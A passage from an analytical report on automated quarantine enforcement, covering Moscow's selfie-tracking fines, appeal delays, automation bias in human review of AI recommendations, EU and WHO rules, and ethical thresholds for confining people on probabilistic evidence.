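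Usually the person affected had to find the error without seeing what the system had recorded. "A" in Israel learned about the WhatsApp chat from an acquaintance, and the Zhengzhou depositors worked out what had happened by comparing their phones. Auditors were much better at counting errors, but by the time they did, most of the people affected had finished their quarantine. People flagged in Chengdu could clear the flag by testing negative, but a test can correct only a mistake about infection. It would not have helped in Moscow, where the mistakes were about whether people had stayed at home.

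### Moscow's Social Monitoring app

Doctors decided whom to confine in Moscow, and the app checked that those people stayed in. Human Rights Watch's *Intrusive tracking app wrongly fines Muscovites* (2020) describes the rules. A mayoral decree of 21 April 2020 confined for two weeks anyone, including children, who tested positive or had symptoms of a respiratory infection, and everyone who lived with them. In this report's terms, the patients were in isolation and the healthy members of their households were in quarantine. The doctor had them sign a form that mentioned the app in small print, and anyone who refused risked forced hospitalisation. Patients then had 24 hours to install the app, according to Meduza's *Self-quarantined Moscow professor says she was fined* (2020).

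The app had access to the phone's location, calls and camera. At random times it sent users a notification to take a selfie immediately, to prove they had not gone out and left the phone behind. Missing a notification or failing to install the app brought an automatic fine of 4,000 roubles (about $56). As far as anyone outside the city government knows, the system used fixed rules, not machine learning.

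By 20 May, 60,000 people had installed the app and the city had issued 53,000 fines. Luxmoore's *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain* reports that Eduard Lysenko, the official in charge of the app, put the fines' value that day at 216 million roubles ($3.1 million). At 4,000 roubles each, that is 54,000 fines, the number The Gleaner's *Virus-tracking app angers thousands in Moscow with fines* (2020) reported two weeks later. About 30% of the people fined had more than one fine. If those people averaged three or four each, the city had fined roughly 30,000 people, or half of the app's users.

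Journalists and Human Rights Watch documented many errors. The app asked some users for a selfie in the middle of the night, and they woke up to a fine. One patient fell asleep in an ambulance on the way to hospital and missed a notification. Irina Karabulatova, a professor who had not left her bed for over a year, was fined after trying several times to install the app and failing. In The Mining Journal's *Virus-tracking app angers 1000s in Moscow with fines* (2020), Vladimir Perevalov says he dutifully took selfies but received three fines, although the app had never sent him a notification. In the same article, a woman who had not installed the app describes receiving two fines for leaving her apartment and asks how an app she didn't have could have tracked her.

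The app also kept running for ten days after a clinic certified that the person's sick leave was over. The person had to go to the clinic to get the certificate, and the app could fine them for the trip.

None of these errors involved wrongly identifying someone as infected. Most of the people affected were ill, and few would have disputed that they should stay home. An authority can be right to confine someone and still punish them for something they did not do.

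The city had a reasonable case for enforcing the rule. Euronews' *Russia's tracking app sparks fury after mistakenly fining users* (2020) reports that Moscow had nearly half of Russia's 414,000 recorded cases at the start of June, and a confirmed patient who goes shopping is a much greater danger than the typical Israeli who received a text. Monitoring by phone is also less coercive than a police guard or confinement in a hospital. But officials defended the fines much less convincingly. The head of the city's technology department said that "no fines were issued by mistake". Officials also said the fines went to people who had repeatedly broken quarantine, yet about 70% of the people fined had received only one. Privacy International's *Moscow quarantine enforcement app creates enforcement problems* notes that officials credited the app with helping to keep the death rate as low as 3.8%,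 but that rate depends on how many mild cases a city detects and how it counts deaths. Without a comparable group that did not use the app, the rate cannot measure what the fines achieved.

The number of fines cannot show that people were breaking the rules either. Marina Khublarova, a mother of seven with a positive test, told Luxmoore that her app asked for a selfie every two hours, day and night. Over 14 days that makes 168 requests. Suppose that someone who never goes out fails 1% of them, because of sleep, a frozen camera or a lost signal. The chance of completing two weeks without a fine is then

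0.99¹⁶⁸ = 18%

and the average person collects 1.7 fines. A failure rate of 0.5% would produce 0.84 fines per person, and the city had issued 0.88 per user by 20 May. This comparison is loose, since many users had received fewer requests by then and some fines had other causes. But a slightly unreliable app could have produced most of Moscow's total even if everybody had stayed at home.

By the end of May, people had filed over 2,500 complaints with the authorities and more than 200 lawsuits. Republic World's *Patients critical of Russia virus tracking app* reports that the city cancelled 468 fines because the app had asked for the selfies at night. Leonid Solovyov, a lawyer working with over 100 of the people fined, said they had to prove they had done nothing wrong, while the city needed only the app's data. He thought officials overturned fines "mostly for show", in the most scandalous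 cases. Karabulatova's case fits his view, since the city cancelled her fines after press coverage, as NDTV reported. The president's human rights council urged the city to cancel all the fines, but Alexei Nemeryuk, the mayor's deputy chief of staff, refused an amnesty, saying, "There's a system for contesting the fines."

Two years later, the city announced an amnesty to help residents whose incomes were falling after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It promised to stop collecting COVID-19 fines and repay 13.6 billion roubles. *Moscow lifts Covid fines to prop up falling incomes* (The Moscow Times, 2022) reports that the only exception was people who had disobeyed orders to self-quarantine. The amnesty therefore excluded anyone the app had wrongly fined for that offence who had not won an appeal.

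### When an appeal takes longer than the order

A successful appeal against confinement saves only the days that remain when the decision arrives, whereas a city can refund a fine even after two years. If an order runs for 14 days from the exposure, the person learns of it on day *n*, and the authority takes *a* days to decide, a successful appeal saves 14 − *n* − *a* days, or none if *n* + *a* is 14 or more.

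| Person learns of the order on | Answer after 1 day | Answer after 3 days | Answer after 7 days | Answer after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 13 days saved | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Day 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Day 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Those savings apply only to people who win. Someone who learns of the order on day 3, with 11 days left, and waits a week for an answer saves 4 days if they win. With a 60% chance of success, they can expect to save 2.4 days (0.6 × 4). If the answer came after one day, they could expect to save 6 days (0.6 × 10). In both cases, the authority could correct the same share of its mistakes and would publish the same success rate.

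Delays also grow fastest when there are the most orders. Suppose 3,000 people appeal each day and the staff can decide 1,500 cases. After two weeks, 21,000 appeals are waiting, which is 14 days' work. Anyone who appeals then will get an answer after the order has ended, however strong their case. Even if the office decided every appeal correctly, it would have no remedy to offer them.

Late notice does the same damage as a late answer. Khublarova learned from a letter that reached her on 19 May that she had been fined twice for 30 April, the day an ambulance took her to hospital. The 19-day delay was longer than the two weeks for which the city confined people. If a faulty phone had caused the fines, she could have been fined every day without knowing it.

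Israel set a 24-hour deadline, but the quarantine continued if the ministry missed it, so the ministry faced no penalty for answering late. If an order lapsed when the authority missed its deadline, the authority would have a reason to hire enough staff. This would also release some infected people, about five in every hundred if the tool were as accurate as Israel's. To reduce that risk, the authority could require daily tests instead of quarantine after the deadline, which the English trials found to be about as safe.

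### What a human reviewer catches

Many people would rather have an official confirm every order to prevent mistakes than correct them afterwards. In *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, Campbell (2026) recommends a similar approach for emergencies, in which experts check AI output at key decision points and the public can seek redress. Whether this would work depends on how often reviewers notice wrong recommendations.

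The experiment that comes closest to confirming a quarantine order is by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject a language model's diagnosis and recommendation in each of 21 short fictional cases. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. In total, the participants rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations (16.5%) and accepted 374 of 748 wrong ones (50%), even though on average they reported less trust in the wrong ones.

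At these rates, reviewers in the imaginary city with 10,890 people on its list would release 4,995 of the 9,990 uninfected people and 148 of the 900 infected. The share of infected people among those still confined would rise from 8.3% to 13.1%. Review would be worthwhile because it would halve the number of needless quarantines, but seven in every eight people still confined would be uninfected. The interviewer in the earlier example, who questioned people and got information the software did not have, left only about 100 uninfected people on the list.

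The participants in this study were a paid online panel whose credentials nobody checked, and some had 45 seconds per case. They found out after each case whether they had been right, an advantage over real officials, who seldom learn which of the quarantine orders they confirmed were mistakes.

Studies that gave doctors more demanding tasks mostly had similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. The half who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

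In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and the assistant improved the doctors' accuracy overall. Counting every matching wrong diagnosis as the assistant's fault would overstate its influence, since doctors often make the same mistake unaided.

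Experience may not protect people from wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step for a breast scan 84.0% of the time with correct AI estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones, and junior residents accounted for most of the drop. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the AI suggestion was wrong. The first ten suggestions in that experiment were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to rely on the rest.

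*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) provides the best evidence against a general tendency to obey software. It compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Reviewers can therefore trust software too little as well as too much, and in epidemic control a reviewer who distrusts a correct warning releases an infected person.

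Reviewers who override the software can also be wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the two differed and the clinicians still rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right only 31.7% of the time. That tool was very accurate, however. In Israel, by contrast, a reviewer who rejected every match would have been right about most people but would not have helped contain the epidemic.

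Two findings about when reviewers fail are worrying for quarantine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately inaccurate score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if the score was labeled as AI-generated. When it was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. A mistaken quarantine order is also a harsh error, so reviewers may correct it less well if it is labeled as coming from an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. Confirming a quarantine order usually takes one click, while releasing someone takes a reason and perhaps an awkward conversation with a superior.

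Better design can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, showed half of them ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and marked each recommendation with a traffic light, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what institutions must give reviewers: training that includes cases known to be wrong, information about the system's limits at the moment of decision, and the authority to override it without harming their careers. Chinese officials, who could lose their jobs over one missed case, plainly lacked that authority.

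Human confirmation would have been useful in Moscow and would have taken little staff time. The city issued about 1,700 fines a day, and at five minutes each, 18 people working eight-hour days could have checked them all. In many cases, the time of the missed selfie or a hospital admission on the same day would have settled the matter. In Israel, the official would have had to spend the five minutes phoning the person. In Zhengzhou, officials had chosen the names themselves, so asking an official to confirm them would not have been a real check.

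### What the rules now require

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An automatic fine or binding quarantine order would qualify. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a national law authorises, provided that the law includes suitable safeguards. The preamble lists human intervention, an explanation and a chance to contest the decision among these safeguards. A government could therefore automate quarantine by passing such a law, and the GDPR lets states restrict the right further for reasons of public health.

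Article 22 can still apply to a decision that includes a token human step. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The European Commission has since proposed rewriting the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise among the member states appears to have dropped the change. The proposal was still unfinished in spring 2026.

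The EU's AI Act treats systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that a person can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, stay alert to over-relying on them, and override them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they have been postponed to 2 December 2027. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

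Even if the Act had been in force, it would have covered few of the systems in these cases. It does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, which describes Moscow's fines, the SOFA score and, as far as outsiders know, Israel's matching rule. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the health risk of people entering the EU, but not quarantine inside a country. A model that learned from patient records, like Epic's, would be covered if a hospital in the EU used it for emergency triage. It is less certain whether "emergency triage" includes taking a ventilator from a patient in intensive care.

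WHO's rule is much shorter. Pujari's (2026) entry on WHO's AI portal, posted on 19 January 2026, allows AI for real-time disease surveillance and outbreak detection, and prohibits "Using AI to track individuals without their consent". The rule permits systems like EIOS but, because it is internal to WHO, does not bind any government. The table shows what would have happened if the authorities in each case had followed each of the three rules, assuming WHO's rule also covered fixed-rule software.

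| Documented error | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act | WHO's internal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israelis matched through a wall or ceiling | Prevented for some, if the reviewer phoned them | Not prevented | Prevented |
| Chengdu residents flagged in the same 800-metre square | Not prevented, since the flag was correct under the rule | Not prevented | Prevented |
| Zhengzhou depositors given red codes | Not prevented, since officials chose the names | Not prevented | Not prevented |
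| Moscow fines for missed night-time selfies | Mostly prevented | Not prevented | Prevented, unless a signature under threat counts as consent |
| Black patients ranked too low by SOFA | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Perryman's last week in Omaha | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

WHO's rule does best because it would have stopped the tracking, but every infected person whom only the tracking found would then have been missed. The rule would have allowed the NHS app, which people chose to install. Article 22 is more selective, but its effect depends on what the human reviewer knows and does. The experiments give little reason to expect much from a reviewer who only looks at the software's output.

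The GDPR's response deadline is also too long for a short quarantine. An organisation has one month to respond to a request under Article 22, and can extend that by two more months if the request is complex. A person under a 14-day order could ask for human intervention on the first day and lawfully receive a reply on the thirtieth, 16 days after the order ended. A state that wants the right to be useful in quarantine has to set a much shorter deadline in its own law.

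## How sure an authority must be before it confines someone

Neither law nor ethics sets a numerical threshold for how sure an authority must be before it confines someone. *Restrictive Measures in an Influenza Pandemic*, a study of public opinion in Canada by Smith, Bensimon and colleagues, starts by noting that there is no agreed threshold for measures such as quarantine. John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows the state to restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others, but *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic* points out that the principle does not specify how much risk justifies how much restriction.

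The threshold formula from the first section also shows what an authority assumes when it confines a group. If a share p of the group is infected, the authority acts as though B, the good done by confining an infected person, were at least (1 − p)/p times C, the harm done by confining an uninfected one. When 6% of the group is infected, there are 94 uninfected people for every 6 infected, so B must be about 16 times C for the good to equal the harm.

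| Group confined or told to stay at home | Share infected | Break-even ratio of B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts named to interviewers, Israel 2020 | 24% | 3 |
| People notified by the NHS app, autumn 2020 | 6% | 16 |
| People found by phone tracing alone, Israel, summer 2020 | 5.2% | 18 |
| Angela Perryman, first order, 18 May 2026 | 5% | 19 |
| Chinatown, 1900–1904, all known cases counted together | At most 3.8% | At least 25 |
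| Angela Perryman, last order, 15 June 2026 | 0.02% to 0.6% | 170 to 5,000 |
| SARS contacts, Taiwan 2003 | 0.04% | 2,300 |
| Space-time companions, Chengdu 2021 | 0.006% | Nearly 16,700 |

The app and the Israeli tool needed almost the same ratio, but Israel's was harder to reach because an order backed by fines has a larger C than advice does. Counting undetected infections would lower both ratios. Israel's would fall to about 10 if 9% of the people confined there were actually infected.

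The Indian government reported a much better yield for Aarogya Setu, a contact-tracing app it made compulsory in some settings. According to Basu (2020), in *Effective Contact Tracing for COVID-19 Using Mobile Phones*, 24% of the users advised to take a test were positive, nearly five times the national rate. But the app also asked users about their health, so some of them may have been advised to test because they had symptoms. They would be expected to test positive more often than healthy people flagged only because their phones had recorded a contact.

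### The least risky person flagged

An average yield above the threshold does not justify confining everybody in the group. Suppose a tool flags 100,000 people, 6% of them are infected, and the benefit of confining an infected person is 16 times the harm of confining an uninfected one. The threshold is then 5.9%, which the programme as a whole just exceeds. Suppose also that the group has the same split Ferretti and colleagues found among the app's contacts, with household members making up 6% of contacts and 40% of infections. The last column gives the net benefit in units of C, the harm of one needless quarantine.

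| Contacts | People | Infected | Yield | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 6,000 | 2,400 | 40% | +34,800 |
| All others | 94,000 | 3,600 | 3.8% | −32,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,000 | 6% | +2,000 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from quarantining household contacts, and the harm of confining the others cancels most of it. The net benefit would be about 17 times greater if the authority quarantined only the household contacts and offered the others a milder measure. Even the 3.8% is an average, and the risk after a typical exposure is about 0.8%, which gives a break-even ratio of 124. An authority should therefore judge a cut-off by the share of people just above it who turn out to be infected, which it can learn only if it records each person's score and later test result.

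B is not a fixed number. If the authority released all 94,000 and did nothing else, 60% of the infected contacts would be free, more than twice the share it could miss while still controlling the outbreak in Peak and colleagues' model. The outbreak might grow, and each infection prevented would then matter more. A government may therefore have to set its threshold somewhat below the one that looked right for one person considered alone, but it would need to show that it could not control the outbreak without confining the extra people.

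### Precaution

The argument for acting early is that outbreaks can grow quickly. If infections double every three and a half days, waiting a week for better evidence quadruples the outbreak, and waiting two weeks multiplies it by 16. The number of contacts to quarantine grows just as fast, so a government that waits for proof may end up confining more people than one that acted on suspicion.

*The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* describes a common version of the precautionary principle, under which officials may restrict people when the science is inconclusive and the risk to health is considerable. *Reconciling civil liberties and public health in the response to COVID-19* contrasts this principle, which lets officials act first, with Canadian civil rights law, which requires the government to justify any limit on a right.

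Britain in March 2020 is a strong example for the precautionary side. The government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. In a report published in November 2025, Heather Hallett's Covid-19 Inquiry concluded from modelling that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. By that estimate, the delay nearly doubled the deaths. Unchecked growth would have increased them even more, but the advice of 16 March had probably already slowed the spread.

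The 23,000 is a model's estimate of something that did not happen, so the exact figure deserves some caution. It also concerns a lockdown, which confines everyone and needs no tool to pick out the infected. The inquiry also found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had brought in milder measures sooner, such as asking people with symptoms and their households to stay at home. This second finding bears directly on quarantine, and it supports acting earlier but not more harshly.

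Critics object that the precautionary principle sets no limit on whom an authority may confine. Any resident of Chengdu might have started an outbreak, so if the mere possibility is enough, an authority may confine anybody. Confinement also has unknown risks, such as those faced by the San Francisco residents who were shut in with plague. *Ethics of digital contact tracing and COVID-19* (Klenk and Duijf, 2020) makes a similar point about tracing apps. Some scientists had used the principle to recommend face masks on thin evidence, but a useless mask does little harm, whereas nobody knew how much harm a useless tracing system might do.

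The American swine flu programme of 1976 is the usual warning against acting too soon. In February a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that perhaps 230 soldiers had caught it. In March President Gerald Ford announced that the government would vaccinate every American. Injections began on 1 October, and officials stopped the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received one. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine caused roughly one additional case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all.

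Counting only deaths, the vaccination programme was a more reasonable gamble than its reputation suggests. If one in 20 of those 400 patients died, the vaccine killed about 20 people. If an epidemic would have killed 100,000 people whom vaccination could save, the programme would save more lives than it took, on average, if the chance of an epidemic was above about 1 in 5,000. In March almost anyone would have put the chance higher than that. By October the virus had not spread beyond the base in eight months, and the chance had fallen, much as Perryman's did with each healthy week in Omaha. The government still went ahead on the decision it had made in March.

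Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme for the health department in 1978, criticised officials for deciding more than they had to and not preparing to reconsider. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to use it. A defender of precaution can accept this criticism, since it concerns how long a decision made under uncertainty should last. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* adds that uncertainty strengthens the case for studying a measure while it is in force. Israel could have studied its phone tracing this way by testing a random sample of the people it confined.

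Sweden had no lockdown in the first phase of the pandemic, and its official Corona Commission criticised the government for not following the precautionary principle. In *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, Nordgren (2023) defends the commission's proposal to make the precautionary principle a guide for future crises. He grants that it lacks clarity, but argues that a principle is meant to give a direction without prescribing a specific action. That is a fair defence of a planning document, but it is little help to an official deciding whom to quarantine, who still needs a threshold for how sure to be.

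### Expected harm and the duty of easy rescue

Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues (2017) take the position closest to the formula in *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health*. They argue that a state may confine people when the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost, including the moral cost of coercion, subject to three constraints. The disease must be severe, which rules out quarantine for viral gastroenteritis even if it would be cost-effective. The state must prefer less restrictive measures, and the restriction must be proportionate to the threat.

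A calculation that favours the public gives the confined person no reason to agree, so Giubilini and colleagues also ask whether people have a moral duty to submit to quarantine. In their view, a state has a stronger justification when it compels people to do something they ought to do anyway. They try to derive the duty to submit from the duty of easy rescue, which the philosopher Peter Singer illustrates with a passer-by who can save a drowning child and would only get muddy clothes.

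How much this duty requires depends on how it is stated. Singer's version requires people to prevent something bad unless they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. If enough lives were at stake, that could oblige a family to sit through quarantine without food. Tim Scanlon's version requires only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Giubilini and colleagues combine the two: the benefit to others must be large relative to the sacrifice, and the sacrifice must be "reasonably bearable" however great the benefit.

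Giubilini and colleagues apply the duty of easy rescue to Sella Kafta, a village of 1,000 people in Sierra Leone that the authorities quarantined for three weeks after one woman died of Ebola. Soldiers and police kept people from moving even between houses. Many families quarantined in West Africa during that epidemic received no food, and the duty of easy rescue doesn't require anyone to accept that. In Sella Kafta, though, organisations brought food, water and solar-powered telephones and helped keep the crops from rotting. Giubilini and colleagues hold that a state must create such conditions if it can, and that richer countries must help if it can't.

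The drowning child is an imperfect comparison because the passer-by can see the child, whereas someone a tool flags has only a chance of rescuing anyone by entering quarantine. Most people flagged are uninfected. Quarantining them protects nobody, so it seems odd to call it a rescue.

The reply is that people also have duties about risks. A driver should slow down near a school even though on most days no child steps into the road. The duty depends on the size of the chance, which can be roughly calculated from the earlier estimates. The next table uses the lower estimate of cases prevented by the British app and, for Israel and Chengdu, the Israeli ministry's assumption that each infected person found meant one infection prevented. The other assumptions are that about 1% of infections were fatal, that each quarantine lasted ten days (three in Chengdu), and that each person who died lost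 ten years of life.

| Programme | Chance that one person's quarantine prevents a death | Days in quarantine per death prevented | Most that a day in quarantine may cost, in lost life |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS app | 1 in 620 | 6,200 | 14 hours |
| Israel's phone tracing | 1 in 2,300 | 23,000 | 4 hours |
| Chengdu | 1 in 2 million | 6 million | 1 minute |

A day at home on full pay is surely less bad than losing 14 hours of life, so the app passes easily. Israel's tool probably passes for someone with a garden and a salary, but may fail for a parent shut in a small flat without income. Chengdu's search fails unless it prevented a lockdown, which was the real argument for it. The table leaves out non-fatal illness, which would favour all three programmes if counted, and assumes that everyone obeyed.

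### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

Courts are reluctant to order a company to pay damages on a 60% probability if the evidence is purely statistical, yet Israel confined people on a 5% probability. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) tries to explain the courts' reluctance. In its example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night and she breaks her legs. She could not see the taxi's colour, but six of every ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That meets the civil standard of proof, "more probable than not", but most people are still uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay.

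Raising the probability does not remove the discomfort. In another of Thomson's cases, Tice and Simonson independently fire at the same man, and a single pellet kills him. Tice fired 95 of the 100 pellets, so the chance that he is guilty is 95%, but nobody would be happy to convict him of murder on that evidence alone. The philosopher Ross, who surveys attempts to explain this reluctance, notes that psychologists have found it in ordinary people too.

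Thomson suggests that people feel these cases lack a causal connection between the evidence and the fact. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. The market share explains nothing about this taxi. A jury that relies on it can be right only by luck, and Thomson has considerable sympathy with the view that imposing liability on that basis is unjust.

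Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, state the difference as a test. They call a belief "sensitive" if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If someone believes a lottery ticket lost because the odds against winning were a million to one, the belief is not sensitive, because they would believe the same if the ticket had won. If they believe it because they read the results in the newspaper, the belief is sensitive, even if the chance of a misprint is also one in a million.

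Several of the flags in this report fail the test. A healthy resident of Chengdu who had been in the square would have received a yellow code, just as an infected one did. Israel's tool fails on the earlier question of exposure, since it would have flagged the neighbour upstairs whether or not the neighbour had met the infected person. A positive laboratory result passes, because a healthy person would very probably have tested negative.

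Thomson's account distinguishes between cases that the formula treats alike. Suppose one person has a 5% chance of infection because she nursed a patient, and another has the same chance because he lives in a district where one resident in 20 is infected. If both turned out to be infected, her nursing would explain her infection much better than his address would explain his. When San Francisco's health board quarantined Jew Ho, it had little evidence against him beyond his address.

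But the two are equally likely to infect others, and an authority that confined only the nurse would allow as many infections as one that confined only the other person, for the sake of a principle about trials. *Flouting Quarantine* (Douglas, 2020) explains why that principle may not carry over to quarantine. A punishment must be proportionate to a wrong, while quarantine is usually justified by its expected public benefit, whether or not anyone did wrong, and ordering it does not declare the person guilty of anything.

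Thomson's own reasoning also allows for a lower standard of certainty. How sure a speaker must be before saying "I know" depends on what the listener would lose by relying on the statement if it is false and by ignoring it if it is true. Society regards the first loss as much worse in a criminal trial, but the second may be far greater in an epidemic, and strangers would bear it.

Enoch and colleagues offer a better reason to keep the distinction, which is that a penalty gives people no reason to behave well if it falls on them whatever they do. They do not think courts should value knowledge for its own sake, and *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, which Enoch also co-wrote, returns to that doubt under the name "knowledge-fetishism". The incentive argument also applies to quarantine. A person who knows that sitting with a patient for an hour leads to two weeks at home has a reason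 to avoid it, but someone whose code turns yellow because of a stranger four streets away can do nothing about it except stop carrying a phone.

Quarantine usually begins with a demand to stay at home, and the state uses force only against people who ignore it. Douglas suggests that wrongdoing may matter at this second stage, since breaking a reasonable quarantine is usually wrong. If so, an authority may make the demand on the basis of a probability, but it needs evidence about the particular person before it punishes a breach. Moscow fined people for missed selfies, which failed the sensitivity test as evidence that they had gone out, because people asleep in bed missed them too.

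### What the state owes the people it confines

A fourth position holds that an authority must consider what it owes the people it confines, as well as the probability. *Limiting Rights and Freedoms in the Context of Ebola* (2015) reports that several scholars want to add a principle of reciprocity to tests like those in the Siracusa Principles. Because people in quarantine bear a burden to keep others safe, those others owe them something in return. Diego Silva and Maxwell Smith, quoted by Giubilini and colleagues, write that the state must "support and compensate that individual for his or her loss".

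In practice, reciprocity means providing food, medical care and pay for missed work. Some of its defenders also include legal protections, such as a hearing, an appeal and an order with a stated end date. They distinguish whether a quarantine is justified from whether the state carries it out legitimately. A quarantine that would prevent an epidemic can be justified but carried out illegitimately if the people inside go hungry.

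Support also makes people more willing to comply. During Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak, about 30,000 people went into quarantine voluntarily, and health officials reported needing only 22 detention orders. No one can say how much of this compliance was due to support, since many people cited civic duty. But in a 2006 American survey, only 57% of respondents said they would stay home at health officials' request if their employer told them to come in.

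Reciprocity also lowers the threshold, because support reduces C. Under the first section's invented weights, pay and food deliveries that halved C for a home order with fines would bring the threshold from 12% to 6%. The price of this support can be modest. If the British government had paid £500 to each of the 1.7 million people the app notified in 2020, it would have spent £850 million, or about £3,000 per case prevented on the lower estimate.

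Critics worry that if paying people lowers the threshold for confining them, a rich government could buy the right to confine almost anyone. Perryman had a room, meals and doctors in Omaha, but these did not make her last week there necessary.

Defenders can answer that reciprocity adds to the other conditions and does not replace them. A measure that fails the least-restrictive-alternative test still fails it when the state compensates the people confined. Compensation may even discourage excessive confinement, because the authority that sets the cut-off then bears part of the cost. If Chengdu had owed every companion three days' wages, it would have paid about 50,000 days' wages for each infection found, and its finance officials would have had reason to question the 800-metre square.

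### Who stays confined when a tool frees the rest

A government can set the right threshold and still distribute quarantine unfairly. Klenk and Duijf start from a lockdown, in which nearly everyone is confined, and ask who gets out when an app allows a government to end it. Models in the spring of 2020 suggested that 30% to 50% of the population would be in quarantine at a given time even with digital tracing, so it mattered a good deal who was in that group.

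Klenk and Duijf expect the app to be unfair for two reasons. People on low incomes are less likely to have jobs they can do from home, so they meet more people and the app flags them more often. People also tend to know others like themselves, so when a cleaner tests positive, the app is likely to send other cleaners home. Klenk and Duijf compare a waiter who takes the underground to work in central London with someone who works from home in the suburbs. The app keeps sending the waiter into quarantine, while the home worker can go to restaurants again.

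They admit that the waiter is no worse off than under a lockdown, and that any measure that frees only some people would have similar effects. But they claim that the gap between the two widens, and that governments should do what they can to prevent it. One could answer that the waiter is more likely to be infected, and that sparing him would put his customers at risk.

The threshold formula partly supports the waiter, though. Two weeks at home cost him his wages, while the suburban worker loses very little, so his C is larger and his threshold should be higher. Doubling the invented value of C would raise it from 12% to 21%. His contact with customers increases B, which lowers the threshold. A government could avoid balancing these effects by paying him, since that would bring his C down to the suburban worker's.

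The other remedy is to find out which contacts are infected. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *On the effectiveness of tracking and testing in SEIR models*, simulated an epidemic in a network of individuals who pass from susceptible to exposed, infectious and removed (recovered, isolated or dead). Each patient would infect 3.6 others on average if nobody took precautions. They compared two uses of contact tracing. In the first, the authority confined patients and all their recent contacts. In the second, it tested the contacts, isolated only those who tested positive, and then tested the contacts of each new case.

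Both policies led to fewer infections and fewer lost working days than isolating only people with symptoms, whatever the level of social distancing. Testing did especially well, often ending the epidemic without confining healthy contacts. This must be partly because each positive test starts a new search, so the authority finds infected people further along the chain whom a quarantine of direct contacts would miss. The daily-testing trials in England had a less ambitious aim and found that testing was about as safe as quarantine.

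Two assumptions in the simulation favour testing. Its basic version sets no limit on the number of tests, although real programmes have a limited supply. When Kolumbus and Nisan set a limit, tracing and testing still did much better than giving the same number of tests to people at random. In some of these runs the limit was 0.5% of the population a day, or about 335,000 tests in a country of 67 million. The model also assumes that tests can detect people who have been exposed but are not yet infectious. Perryman's blood tests in May 2026 could not do that for Andes virus, so officials could not replace her quarantine with a test and had to decide how low her chance of infection must be before they released her.
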